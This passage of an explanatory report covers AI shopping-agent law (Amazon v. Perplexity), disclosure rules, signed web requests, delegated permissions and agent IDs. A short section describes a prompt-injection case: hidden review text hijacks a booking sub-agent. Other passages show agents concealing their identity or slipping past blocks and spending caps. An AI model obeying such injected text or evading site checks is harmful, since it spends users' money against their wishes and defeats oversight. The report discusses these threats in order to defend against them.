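The civil liberties groups were most concerned about Amazon's choice of law. Congress wrote the CFAA in the 1980s to punish computer break-ins, and courts give its terms the same meaning in civil and criminal cases. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that Amazon's reading would let websites outlaw password managers and the screen readers that blind people use. In 2020 Facebook threatened to use hacking laws against the makers of a small alternative browser because the browser changed how Facebook's pages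 looked and worked.

A joint brief by the American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute (ACLU, 2026) describes the risk to journalists and researchers. One project gave volunteers a browser that recorded what Facebook and YouTube showed them. Other researchers wanted to create fictitious profiles on housing and job sites to test for racial discrimination. The Electronic Frontier Foundation adds a study that used browser automation to send enquiries to Airbnb hosts and found them 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names. Such tests may fail if the software identifies itself, because the people or website being tested can then behave differently.

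These examples are good reasons not to criminalize undisclosed automation. They are weaker reasons to let a shopping agent conceal that it is an agent, since placing an order does not depend on the seller's ignorance. Amazon's security and billing arguments are a stronger case for labeling agents than for banning them. A law could require the label and limit what websites may do with it, but the CFAA does neither because it deals only with unauthorized access.

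### Who "accesses" the website?

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies during a case. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had entered Amazon's systems without authorization. She barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's store and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected. Permission from customers was not enough, because Amazon had refused to give Perplexity permission.

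She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Power Ventures ran a website that combined people's accounts from several social networks. It had its users' consent to send promotional messages through Facebook, but it continued after Facebook told it to stop, and the court held it liable.

Perplexity appealed, and Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction before it could take effect on 17 March. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the case could be seen as a user giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. Stockopedia quotes him as adding that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy".

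The court threw out the injunction on 4 August. To win under this part of the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or beyond its authorization, and so obtained information from a protected computer and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The judges decided that Amazon would probably fail to show access. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) sets out their reasoning.

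The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court took that word to mean a person. The Assistant is a tool, however advanced, so it could not be the one accessing Amazon. Perplexity can count as a person in law, but the court understood access to mean entering a computer system, and Perplexity's servers had only received screenshots from the customer's computer and sent instructions back. The customer was therefore the one who had entered Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

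The judges said that *Power Ventures* did not settle the matter, because that decision was mainly about authorization and assumed that the company had accessed Facebook. Power Ventures' own systems had also caused messages to go out on Facebook directly. The court considered a case about a browser extension a closer parallel. That extension collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer, although the Assistant did more than that.

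Amazon's California claim failed for the same reason. The state's law defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer, but it still applies to the person who causes the access.

The court also invoked the rule of lenity, under which judges read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. Ropes & Gray notes that the court was concerned Amazon's reading could expose customers to prosecution for using an AI-assisted browser. The judges also did not think Amazon had shown much harm. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that they found the risk of a poor price or product choice weak and abstract, and Amazon's security concerns unconvincing. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

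The distinction between the customer's computer and Perplexity's servers is clear in law but less so in engineering. Amazon's lawyer told the judges that the shopping would stop if someone cut the connection to Perplexity, so the customer could not be acting alone. Educated Guesswork replies that Perplexity could put a smaller model on the customer's computer so that the Assistant worked without the connection, and Amazon would be just as unhappy. Conversely, a company could send requests through customers' browsers for its own purposes. All the traffic would come from the customers' machines, yet most engineers would say that the company was visiting the website. Where a request comes from is therefore an imperfect guide to who is in control.

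### What the ruling left open

The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Its decision assessed Amazon's chances of winning on the evidence so far and was not a final judgment. Cooley notes that the result might change if a company had more control over its agent, or if the company's servers contacted the website directly. A court could therefore reach the opposite result for an agent that runs in its maker's data centre, even if a customer gave it the same instruction to buy batteries.

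The ruling also did not give agents a right to access websites or to conceal that they are agents. In a footnote, the court said Amazon could still enforce its terms of service. Ropes & Gray lists breach of contract, unfair competition and trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property, in this case a server) as claims website owners may still bring.

A contract claim is difficult because Perplexity may not be a party to the contract. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* notes that Amazon's rules on agents are addressed to the users who deploy them, so customers may be the ones breaking them. Suing customers one by one would be slow and unpopular. Amazon might argue that Perplexity accepted the terms when it ran its own accounts for Buy with Pro, though those accounts were for an earlier product.

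An earlier case suggests that a contract claim can succeed even when a claim under hacking law fails. LinkedIn could not use the CFAA to stop a company called hiQ from collecting public profiles. A district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted by MLex (2026), Amazon warned of "rogue actions and unintended consequences" if website owners could not set terms for agents. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

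On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal because the August ruling depends on the court's understanding of which computers communicate with which.

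Amazon had meanwhile begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorized agent was violating the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse uses passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Amazon evidently found a way to recognise Muse without a label, at least for a time, but an agent's maker can quickly undo such a block, as Comet's update in 2025 showed.

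### What disclosure laws require

The CFAA does not require an agent to say what it is. Several newer laws do require AI systems to disclose that they are AI, but those laws were written mostly for chatbots that talk to people.

| | EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | California's 2018 bot law | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose | The system's provider, through its design | Whoever uses the bot | The company offering the AI product or service |
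| To whom | People who interact directly with the system | A person in California whom the bot would otherwise mislead | The product's users |
| What | That they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | That it is a bot | That the product or service uses AI, before they use it |
| Highest penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | $2,500 per violation, under the state's unfair competition law | 30 million won |

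The European duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The amendment that took effect in July postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but did not change this date. It also gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to meet the separate duty in Article 50 to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect.

Article 50(1) protects "natural persons", meaning human beings. Websites and other agents are not natural persons, so this rule does not require Comet to disclose to Amazon's servers that it is an AI. The customer who instructs Comet already knows that it is one. The duty could apply if an agent emailed a hotel receptionist or chatted with Amazon's support staff, because it would then be dealing with a human being, but this might depend on whether the provider intended the agent for such conversations.

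California's law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead a person about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message and so encourage a sale or influence a vote. The law defines "person" to include companies, so in principle a business could be the party deceived. But it defines a bot as an account whose actions are all, or nearly all, automated. A customer's Amazon account that the Assistant uses now and then would hardly fit that definition, and an honest order for batteries doesn't deceive anyone about its content. An account would come closer if an agent ran it entirely and sent sellers false messages to get a bargain.

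South Korea's Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The Act covers generative AI and "high-impact" AI, which means systems used in areas such as health care and lending. The company must notify its own users. A shop visited by someone else's agent is not a user of that agent, so the company does not have to notify the shop.

### How many agents identify themselves

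*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Staufer, Feng and colleagues published in February 2026, surveyed the documentation of 30 agents: 12 chat applications with agent features, five browser agents and 13 products for automating business tasks. The researchers chose products that could act with some independence, had a substantial market presence and were available for general use. They recorded 45 kinds of information about each product through the end of 2025, using public sources and correspondence with developers.

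For 21 of the 30, they found no documentation that the agent discloses by default, to users or third parties, that it is an AI. Seven published stable user-agent strings and the internet address ranges their agents use, which a website can compare with its incoming traffic. Some others used strings resembling Chrome's, as Comet did.

The index counts what developers document, so an agent that identifies itself would still be among the 21 if its developer hadn't documented this. The figure also combines disclosure to users with disclosure to third parties, and it gives a little-used business tool the same weight as a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. A shop therefore can't use it to work out what share of its visiting agents are identifiable.

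## Signed requests and delegated permissions: proving which agent is calling and for whom

An AI agent can sign its requests so that websites can recognise it. A signature is much harder to fake than the user-agent string that let Comet pass for Chrome. Suppose a traveller asks her agent to book a room at the Harbour Hotel before Friday evening for no more than 300 euros. The agent's signature shows the hotel's website which service is calling. The agent needs separate proof that the traveller allowed the purchase, because the signature would be equally valid if she had never asked for the booking.

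### How an agent signs a web request

Programs fetch web pages by sending requests in a format called HTTP. Each request carries several *headers*, short labelled lines such as the user-agent string. In February 2024 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, published HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a general method for signing these requests. *Web Bot Auth* is a set of rules for using that method with automated software. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft. Meunier works for Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects traffic for many websites, and Major works for Google.

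A signed request carries three extra headers.

| Header | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The web address where the agent's operator publishes its public keys |
| Signature-Input | A list of the signed parts of the request, the times at which the signature begins and expires, a fingerprint of the key, and a tag that marks the signature as Web Bot Auth |
| Signature | The signature itself |

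The agent must sign either the domain name of the site it is contacting or the full address of the page, along with its Signature-Agent entry and the details in Signature-Input. Operators usually publish their public keys in a file at a fixed location on their own domain. When the hotel's server receives a signed request, it follows these steps.

1. It reads the three headers and sets aside any signature without the Web Bot Auth tag.
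2. It looks for the key in its stored copy of the operator's file. If it has no copy, it downloads the file over a secure connection.
3. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it actually received and checks the signature against the public key.
4. It checks that the signature has not expired.
5. It applies the hotel's own rules for that operator, such as a limit on searches per minute.

The receiving server has to look up the key and the operator's address as a pair. Otherwise a fraudster could sign a request with his own key but give the address of a famous agent's operator. If the server had already stored the fraudster's key from some other site and searched by key alone, it would accept the signature and attribute the request to the famous agent. The agent's operator could not detect this, because the receiving server would never have contacted the operator's server.

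According to minutes from an IETF meeting in Montréal (IETF, 2025), Jonathan Hoyland raised the related risk that anyone can post someone else's public key on their own site. The draft deals with this partly by making the agent sign the Signature-Agent entry, so that nobody without the private key can put a different address on the request. Meunier and Major also recommend that the server publishing the public keys sign its response with each matching private key, to prove that it has them.

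Because the hotel recognises the address and not the key, an operator can replace its keys and keep its reputation. It can also abandon the address and start again under another, which Meunier and Major do not try to prevent. They designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise their software. A domain name costs a few euros a year, so a hotel that gave generous terms to every new address would soon face the cheap-pseudonym problem that Friedman and Resnick described.

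### Catching a replayed request

A signature that covers only the hotel's domain name is valid for any request to that hotel until it expires. If the agent signs a search for room prices this way, someone who copies the headers can attach them to a booking or a cancellation. Encryption hides the headers from strangers on the network, but a company that relays the traffic can see them, and a badly configured server may write them to a log.

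The agent can make a copied signature less useful by signing more of the request. It can sign the page address and the method, which distinguishes fetching a page from submitting a form. To protect the form's contents, such as the dates and the guest's name, it must also add and sign a digest, a short fingerprint of those contents. The draft leaves all this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages. A hotel would be wise to require it for purchases.

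An exact copy of the request would still pass. To catch one, the hotel needs a *nonce*, a random value that the agent uses only once. The hotel stores each nonce until its signature expires and refuses any second request that contains the same value. Suppose the agent creates a signature at 12:00:00 that lasts one minute, and a thief resends the request at 12:00:40. The signature is still valid, but the hotel refuses the request because it has already seen the nonce. After 12:01:00, the hotel no longer needs the stored nonce because the expiry check rejects any copy.

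A site that receives 1,000 signed requests a second would have to store 60,000 nonces if signatures last a minute, and 86.4 million if they last 24 hours, the longest lifetime the draft recommends. All the site's servers must share one list, or a thief can send a copied request to a server that never received the original.

The draft does not require nonces. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare does not check for repeated nonces and instead advises agents to let signatures expire after about a minute. A request replayed before its signature expires would therefore pass Cloudflare's check. The hotel can add its own protection by numbering each order and refusing to process the same number twice.

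A thief who obtains the private key can produce fresh signatures, so short lifetimes and nonces don't help. The operator's only remedy is to delete the key from its published file, and each website keeps accepting the key until it next downloads the file. In the draft's example, sites may keep their copy for a day. If the operator's server is down, sites keep using the old copy for longer, since otherwise an outage would cut off the operator's agents everywhere.

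### Who signs and who checks

Companies began using Web Bot Auth long before the IETF adopted a draft. Cloudflare proposed the scheme in May 2025 and added it to its verified bots programme that July. The IETF approved a working group in October, but the group did not adopt a document until 1 September 2026.

Rijo lists the main users as of September 2026. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Google signs some of the requests from its Google-Agent, describes the feature as experimental, and advises sites to keep checking internet addresses as their main method. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a cloud service on which other companies run agents, signs the traffic from its browser. Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, and Vercel, Shopify and Stytch have added support for checking them. Visa and Mastercard worked with Cloudflare to build their schemes for agent purchases, Visa's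 Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay, on the same signing method.

At the Harbour Hotel, a valid signature shows that the sender of the request holds a key published at a certain address. Meunier and Major stress that it does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request. They leave delegation to other standards.

### Proving what the traveller allowed

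Software usually gets limited access to an account through OAuth, a standard that lets the traveller grant that access without sharing her password. If she has an account with the hotel, OAuth works as follows.

1. The agent sends her to the hotel's login page with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. She logs in and approves the list.
3. The hotel's login server gives the agent a one-time code, which the agent exchanges for an *access token*, a string that stands for her approval and expires after a set time.
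4. The agent sends the token with each request, and the booking system checks that the token covers what the agent is trying to do.

Booth and colleagues note that OAuth is already the main way to authorize agents under the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. But OAuth permissions are often as broad as "make bookings". An extension lets a token carry narrower limits, such as one hotel and at most 300 euros. Another extension ties a token to the agent's private key, so a stolen copy is useless by itself.

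The hotel may not learn much from an OAuth token about the agent or the person behind it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending OAuth, and the OpenID Connect login standard built on it, with three linked tokens. An identity token from the traveller's login provider identifies her. An agent token describes the software, including its capabilities and limits. A delegation token refers to both and states what the agent may do for her and until when. A hotel that checks all three can tell that software is acting, for whom and within what limits.

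South and colleagues also considered how to express those limits. A booking system cannot enforce an instruction such as "find somewhere nice and not too expensive", so they suggested translating such instructions into structured rules that people can inspect. The translation could be wrong, so the traveller would need to see the rule "Harbour Hotel, at most 300 euros, until Friday at 18:00" before she approved it.

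When an agent books a hotel room, the bank needs proof that the customer agreed to pay, and permission to book does not provide it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is designed to supply this proof through signed statements called *mandates*. If the customer is present when the agent finds a room, the hotel signs an offer with the exact room, dates and price, and she signs it too, which makes it a cart mandate. If she wants the agent to buy when she is not present, she signs an intent mandate in advance with her conditions. The card network and her bank also receive a payment mandate, which records that an agent took part and whether she was present.

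A cart mandate would be better evidence in a dispute than an intent mandate because the user approved one particular purchase. If she had signed an intent mandate for "a quiet room" and the agent booked one above the bar, her signature would prove what she asked for but not that the room met her description.

### Checking a chain of permissions

The agent may hand part of the job to another program. Suppose it lets a sub-agent spend up to 200 euros to reserve the room and keeps 100 euros for parking and breakfast. The hotel has never dealt with the sub-agent, so the sub-agent sends the hotel the whole chain of permissions.

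| | Traveller's permission to the agent | Agent's permission to the sub-agent | Sub-agent's booking request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | Harbour Hotel | Harbour Hotel | Harbour Hotel |
| Amount | Up to €300 | Up to €200 | €180 |
| Time | Until Friday, 18:00 | Until Thursday, 12:00 | Wednesday, 15:00 |
| May pass it on? | Once | No | – |
| Signed with | Traveller's key | Agent's key | Sub-agent's key |
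| Names as holder | Agent's key | Sub-agent's key | – |

The hotel accepts the traveller's key because a login provider or bank it trusts has vouched for it. It uses that key to check her signature on the permission she gave the agent. That permission names the agent's key, which the hotel uses to check the permission the agent gave the sub-agent. The second permission names the key for checking the booking request. The hotel then checks that the price (180) is within the sub-agent's limit (200), and that this is within the agent's limit (300). The first permission lasts until Friday and the second until Thursday, so both are still in date when the request arrives on Wednesday. Finally, the hotel checks that neither the traveller nor the agent has withdrawn permission.

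If the sub-agent changes its limit from 200 to 250 euros, the agent's signature no longer matches. If the agent tries to pass on a limit of 350 euros, all the signatures are genuine, but the hotel refuses because 350 is more than 300.

Many existing systems cannot support this check. The IETF's August 2026 draft *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* recommends that each delegation step only narrow the authority. It explains that ordinary bearer tokens usually carry a fixed set of permissions, and that often only the issuer enforces the rule against widening them. A hotel that receives such a token has to trust that the issuer applied the rule. The draft also notes that companies whose agents meet online generally have no prior agreement about whom to trust.

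Total spending can exceed the traveller's limit even if every link in the chain narrows the permission. Suppose her limit is 300 euros. The agent could allow two sub-agents to spend up to 200 euros each, and each could book a room for 180. Both chains would pass, but the bookings would total 360 euros. The hotel can prevent this by keeping a running total of spending under her original permission. If she had allowed the agent to use any hotel in town, no single hotel would see all the bookings, so the bank or card network would have to keep the total.

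### What valid checks miss

An attacker who takes control of an agent through prompt injection can use the agent's permission. Suppose a guest review on the hotel's website contains hidden text that tells agents to choose a non-refundable room for 195 euros. The sub-agent obeys and signs the booking. Its key is genuine, the price is below the 200-euro limit and the hotel is the right one, so the hotel finds nothing wrong. The permission still limits the damage, because the attacker cannot spend 2,000 euros or send the money to another business. Booth and colleagues asked for advice on preventing such injections and on containing them.

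An agent can also avoid the checks by working inside the traveller's own browser session. The hotel then receives her login cookie but no signature or statement of what she allowed, as Amazon did with Comet. The hotel cannot treat the missing signature as suspicious, because people browsing for themselves do not send one either. Meunier and Major say that a site learns nothing about the sender from an unsigned request.

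Even a signed request may not identify the software precisely enough. Rijo reports that Amazon Bedrock AgentCore signs requests with one key for the whole service, and that Amazon plans to add keys for individual customers. With the service-wide key, the hotel can tell that a request came through AgentCore, but not which customer's agent sent it or which running copy of that agent. If one agent makes fake bookings and the hotel blocks the address, it also blocks all the other AgentCore agents.

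OAuth has the same weakness, because it gives each registered application a client identifier that many copies of the application can share. Flanagan reports that two IETF working groups discussed the assumptions behind these identifiers at a joint session in San Francisco in November 2026. She gives the example of an agent that creates a sub-agent for part of a task, and asks what a service needs to know about the sub-agent. In the booking chain, the hotel can hold one running copy responsible only if each copy has its own key. The hotel cannot tell from the chain whether the operator has installed the same key on a thousand copies.

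These gaps strengthen Loosemore's case for limiting the action itself, whoever asks for it. Besides asking the traveller to confirm a booking, the hotel could cap her account's daily spending. Confirmation works only if the agent cannot give it. An agent that reads her email could click a link in a confirmation message, so an app that requires her fingerprint would be better.

Asking about every purchase would defeat the purpose of having an agent, so the hotel might ask only about purchases over 100 euros. But a hijacked agent could then make three purchases of 90 euros each, so the threshold has to apply to the running total. Signatures are still useful because the hotel can't work out from caps and confirmations whom to bill for a loss or which operator to warn.

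### NIST and the IETF

NIST took comments on its February 2026 concept paper until 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a talk Galluzzo gave on 10 November, reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses. Galluzzo, who co-wrote the concept paper, was to explain how the responses had shaped a planned project to demonstrate how agents can be identified, authenticated and authorized.

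The concept paper proposes a practical guide based on examples that NIST would build in its laboratories from commercial products. Booth and colleagues were considering several existing standards besides OAuth, including SPIFFE and SCIM. SPIFFE gives running programs cryptographic identities, which could help distinguish copies of the same agent. SCIM automates the creation and removal of accounts, so a company could withdraw an agent's access to many systems at once.

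The possible uses described in the paper are office assistants, security analysis and software development. In each, an employer controls both the agents and the systems they enter, so it can issue every key itself and decide what each permission means. The Harbour Hotel does not control a stranger's agent.

Several IETF groups are working on the problem. *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the charter of the group responsible for signed requests, starts from the case of automated clients that may want to authenticate themselves securely. Some engineers doubted early on that the group had a clear enough problem to solve. According to the minutes of the Montréal meeting in November 2025, Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell asked the group to define the uses first. Campbell also suggested that mutual TLS, an existing method in which both sides prove their identity when they open a secure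 connection, would cost less.

Meunier and Major argue that a signature inside the request survives when a company such as Cloudflare relays it. A proof tied to the connection covers the request only as far as the first relay.

The November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, IETF 127, also held a session called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT), on recording what agents do and on whose authority. The IETF had declined a proposal for such a session on 6 July, according to the document history in Kühlewind (2026), *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. The session was still an early step. Its agenda ruled out presentations of particular solutions and gave the longest slot, 30 minutes, to an open discussion of what a future working group should cover.

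### Linking a person's activities

The IETF draft *Agent Auditing Architecture* (May 2026) is meant to let an auditor use such a record to trace how what the user wanted led to what the agent did, including every delegation and authorization decision. After a bad booking, that would help establish whether the traveller, the agent or the sub-agent made the mistake.

The same record could reveal a lot about her. Suppose her agent books a hotel on Monday, orders medicine on Tuesday and applies for a job on Wednesday. If it presents a permission she signed with the same key each time, the companies can match their records. The pharmacy and the employer learn they are dealing with the same person, and the hotel can supply her name. Flanagan worries that companies could make this possible unintentionally through the information they exchange to trust an agent. She lists other things people may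 want to keep separate, such as a disability, a search for affordable housing or plans for retirement.

One defence is to use a different key and pseudonym for each service. OpenID Connect already lets a login provider give each website a different identifier for the same user. The hotel and the pharmacy then cannot match her by that identifier, although the login provider can still link the two identifiers.

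*Selective disclosure* lets the holder of a credential reveal only some of the facts in it. The issuer combines each fact with a random value, computes a fingerprint of the result and signs the list of fingerprints. To prove that the traveller allowed a purchase of up to 300 euros, her software reveals that fact and its random value. The hotel recomputes the fingerprint and finds it on the signed list, but can't learn the other facts from their fingerprints. However, the signed list is the same each time, so two services that compare copies can tell that they were shown the same credential. The issuer can avoid this by giving her a batch of credentials to use once each. More advanced methods let her prove that she has a valid signature without showing it.

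Meunier and Major advise against tying a signing key to an individual. If millions of people use an agent whose requests are all signed with its operator's key, the signature reveals little about any of them. They also recommend replacing keys to limit tracking, but this gives limited protection because they designed the protocol so that a site can recognise an agent by its address after its keys change. A person who runs her own agent from her own domain would therefore be recognisable to every site it visits. One of the draft's examples is such an agent, with the name Alice in its address.

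The IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (draft, July 2026) discusses the harm that identifying every bot could do to the open web. One general approach to anonymous authentication uses the blind signatures that Friedman and Resnick suggested for pseudonyms. An issuer could sign 1,000 single-use tokens a day for each agent without seeing them, and the agent would use one token per request. Websites could then limit traffic without learning which agent sent each request. But a site could not recognise an agent that had behaved badly the day before, and it would have to trust the issuer not to give the same operator extra tokens under many names.

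How much privacy a user gains when her agent hides its identity depends on the task. The hotel needs the guest's name, and probably her card number and phone number, which would link her bookings even if the agent hid its identity. An agent that only compares prices needs to reveal none of these, so its user would lose much more privacy with a permanent identifier than without one.

The tension with auditing is harder to remove, because the detail that makes a full record of a delegation useful also makes it intrusive. Each company could keep only its own part of the record, under a different pseudonym, and the agent's operator would connect the parts in a dispute. The operator would then hold the complete history, and the traveller would have to trust it to protect that history and open it only for good reason.

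### Large companies as gatekeepers

The protocol for signed requests needs no central authority. Anyone with a domain can publish a key, and any website can check a signature from an agent it hasn't dealt with before. This helps small operators in one respect, because the older method of recognising an agent by its internet address favours companies that can afford their own blocks of addresses, which Meunier and Major describe as expensive and slow to buy.

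In practice, many websites leave the checking to the company that relays their traffic. Rijo reports that Cloudflare requires operators to register with it before it counts their signed requests as verified. Cloudflare began testing a service that lets websites charge crawlers, the programs that collect web pages in bulk, on the same day in July 2025 that it added signatures to its verified bots programme. Websites need to identify a crawler before they can bill for its visits. The same company helped to write the standard, decides which signers count as verified on its network and sells a service that depends on that verification.

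Tori Noble of the Electronic Frontier Foundation argues, in an article Techdirt reprinted as *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF* (2026), that sites could use signed identities to block competitors, dissidents and anyone who has not paid. She accepts that aggressive bots can slow websites down or knock them offline, but warns that if sites admitted only bots on an approved list, researchers, archivists and small companies might lose access to public pages.

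Meunier and Major write that their draft gives websites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently, but this only describes the protocol and does not bind websites. Once most large agents sign their requests, a site or relay company will find it easy to block all unsigned automated requests.

Some alternatives would concentrate power further. Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* criticises proposals such as Web Environment Integrity, which would require users to prove to websites that their devices and software are "trusted". Mozilla objects that a handful of companies that make operating systems and hardware would then decide which devices and programs may use the web. More people can take part if any domain owner can sign requests.

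The worry is more serious for reading public pages than for buying a hotel room. A buyer already needs a card or bank account that the hotel accepts, so Visa and Mastercard were gatekeepers before agents arrived. Their new schemes could let them choose among agents as well as customers. A researcher collecting public prices, however, has so far needed nobody's approval. A website could protect that freedom by letting unsigned visitors read its pages at a limited rate, and asking for signatures and permissions only when an agent wants to log in or spend money.

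## IDs for AI systems: giving each running agent a record

A signed request may identify only the agent's operator, so the Harbour Hotel might not know whether the same agent spammed other hotels that morning. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running agent its own ID, linked to a record that others can consult.

### What the ID contains

An ID consists of an identifier, which is a unique string, and attributes, which are any facts that might help someone deal with the agent. It belongs to an instance, which Chan and colleagues define as one user's history of interaction with a system, such as a single chat session. Instances of the same product can behave very differently because users give them different instructions, attackers hijack some, and some malfunction. A single record for the whole product would not show these differences.

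Suppose an agent that gathers recommendations for its user starts spamming discussion forums. Each forum can cancel the API key it gave the agent, but the agent can move to another forum, and the forums can't tell from their separate keys that it is the same agent. If the agent presents the same ID everywhere, the forums can report that ID to its operator, who can match the reports and shut the agent down.

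The operator would issue the ID. Chan and colleagues suggest that it link to the system's documentation, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created the system or were created by it. It could also name the operator, so people know whom to contact, and list certifications. For example, an auditor might check the agent's history for prompt injections and add a certificate. The auditor would have to read the whole history, which Chan and colleagues recognise as a privacy problem.

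Websites, users and other agents would receive the ID when they dealt with the agent, and auditors and regulators could get it later from records. Not everyone would see every attribute. The user's name, for instance, might be available only to the authorities.

Even a signed record may be wrong or out of date. Chan and colleagues note that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document describing the system.

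IDs also cost money and put privacy at risk, and their wider effects are uncertain. Chan and colleagues would therefore start with the activities in which agents can do the most harm, such as making large payments or contacting people. Even for these, they would have services admit agents without IDs but limit how fast those agents can make requests.

### From a tail number to a responsible party

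Chan and colleagues compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that aircraft's history of incidents and maintenance. The tail number would help if, for example, a panel fell off a Boeing 747 during take-off and crushed a parked car.

1. An airport camera has recorded the tail number.
2. The national aircraft register gives the owner, who says which airline was flying the plane.
3. The maintenance history shows which workshop last fitted the panel.
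4. Investigators find that the workshop used the wrong bolts. The car's owner now knows whom to hold responsible, and the airline can check other planes that the workshop repaired.

Knowing only that the plane was a 747 would have left investigators with hundreds of candidates.

Chan and colleagues describe a similar investigation for agents. A user tells an agent to run a phone scam, and the agent creates sub-agents to make the calls, some of them through other operators.

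1. The phone company requires an ID from each sub-agent and stores it with the record of each call.
2. Victims complain, and the phone company passes the records to the police.
3. The police take the IDs to the sub-agents' operators, with a warrant if necessary.
4. The sub-agents' records link to the agent that created them, and that agent's operator can identify the user.

The police could also trace the sub-agents' internet addresses, so Chan and colleagues claim only that IDs would save time in this case. The IDs may not lead the police to the user if he runs the agents on his own computer or chooses operators that do not issue IDs. Someone who copies an agent can also copy its ID, so an ID may not identify a single agent the way a tail number identifies a single aircraft.

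### What makes it the same agent tomorrow

Suppose the Harbour Hotel has dealt with an agent for a year without trouble. During that year the agent's memory grew, and its owner replaced the model, rewrote the instructions and then sold the agent to someone else. The agent still signs with the same key, but it is not obvious that its good record should still count.

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, would consider an agent the same one after its model changes. They define a lasting agent by its installed identity, its memory and its own software, including its instructions and tools. All three may change, provided that each version descends from the last through authorized, recorded steps. They moved one agent from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude, and it kept its identity, memory and task records. They stress that this does not show that the agent behaved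 the same way afterwards.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record for banks that is much easier to invalidate. It describes one deployment at one time, including the model version, tools, credentials, hosting and accountable owner. A new model, an added tool or a weaker control can void the record or narrow what it covers. Chan and colleagues would also change the part of the ID that names the system when its model changes, but would keep the same ID when a user reopens a saved session.

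These rules suit different purposes. An unpaid bill should stay on the agent's record when its model changes, but a safety test of the old model is weak evidence about the new one. The hotel needs a history of which configuration was running, and who owned the agent, at the time of each incident or test.

Copying is harder to deal with. If the owner copies the agent's files to two servers, both copies have the same identifier and possibly the same key. Zhao and Zhao let only one copy act as the continuing agent. Before a move, the old copy stops work and loses its authority, and any system that follows their rules rejects its requests. A stolen copy with working passwords could ignore those rules, so outside services would have to cancel the passwords. Chan and colleagues would give each branch of a conversation a new ID linked to the original, but a user could avoid the link by pasting the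 old conversation into a new session.

The hotel cannot confirm the agent's identity by asking it. Zhao and Zhao warn that in a new session an agent may give the name of its model or chat account instead of its own. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark for long-lived agents, also found that models sometimes leave out parts of the identity they were given.

### Checking what software is running

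An operator can also change an agent without telling anyone. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) notes that an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) explains that signed logs may not reveal the compromise, because the software under suspicion writes them.

*Attestation* is signed evidence of what software is running. The most useful kind comes from hardware that the operator cannot alter. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) used this kind to prove that an agent's answers passed through a particular safety filter.

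1. The developer loads the filter, and the code that connects it to the agent, into a protected area of a computer.
2. The hardware computes a fingerprint of this code.
3. When the agent answers a question, the hardware signs a statement containing the code's fingerprint and another fingerprint made from the question and answer.
4. The user's computer checks the signature, compares the code's fingerprint with one computed from the published source code, and confirms that the statement matches the question and answer.

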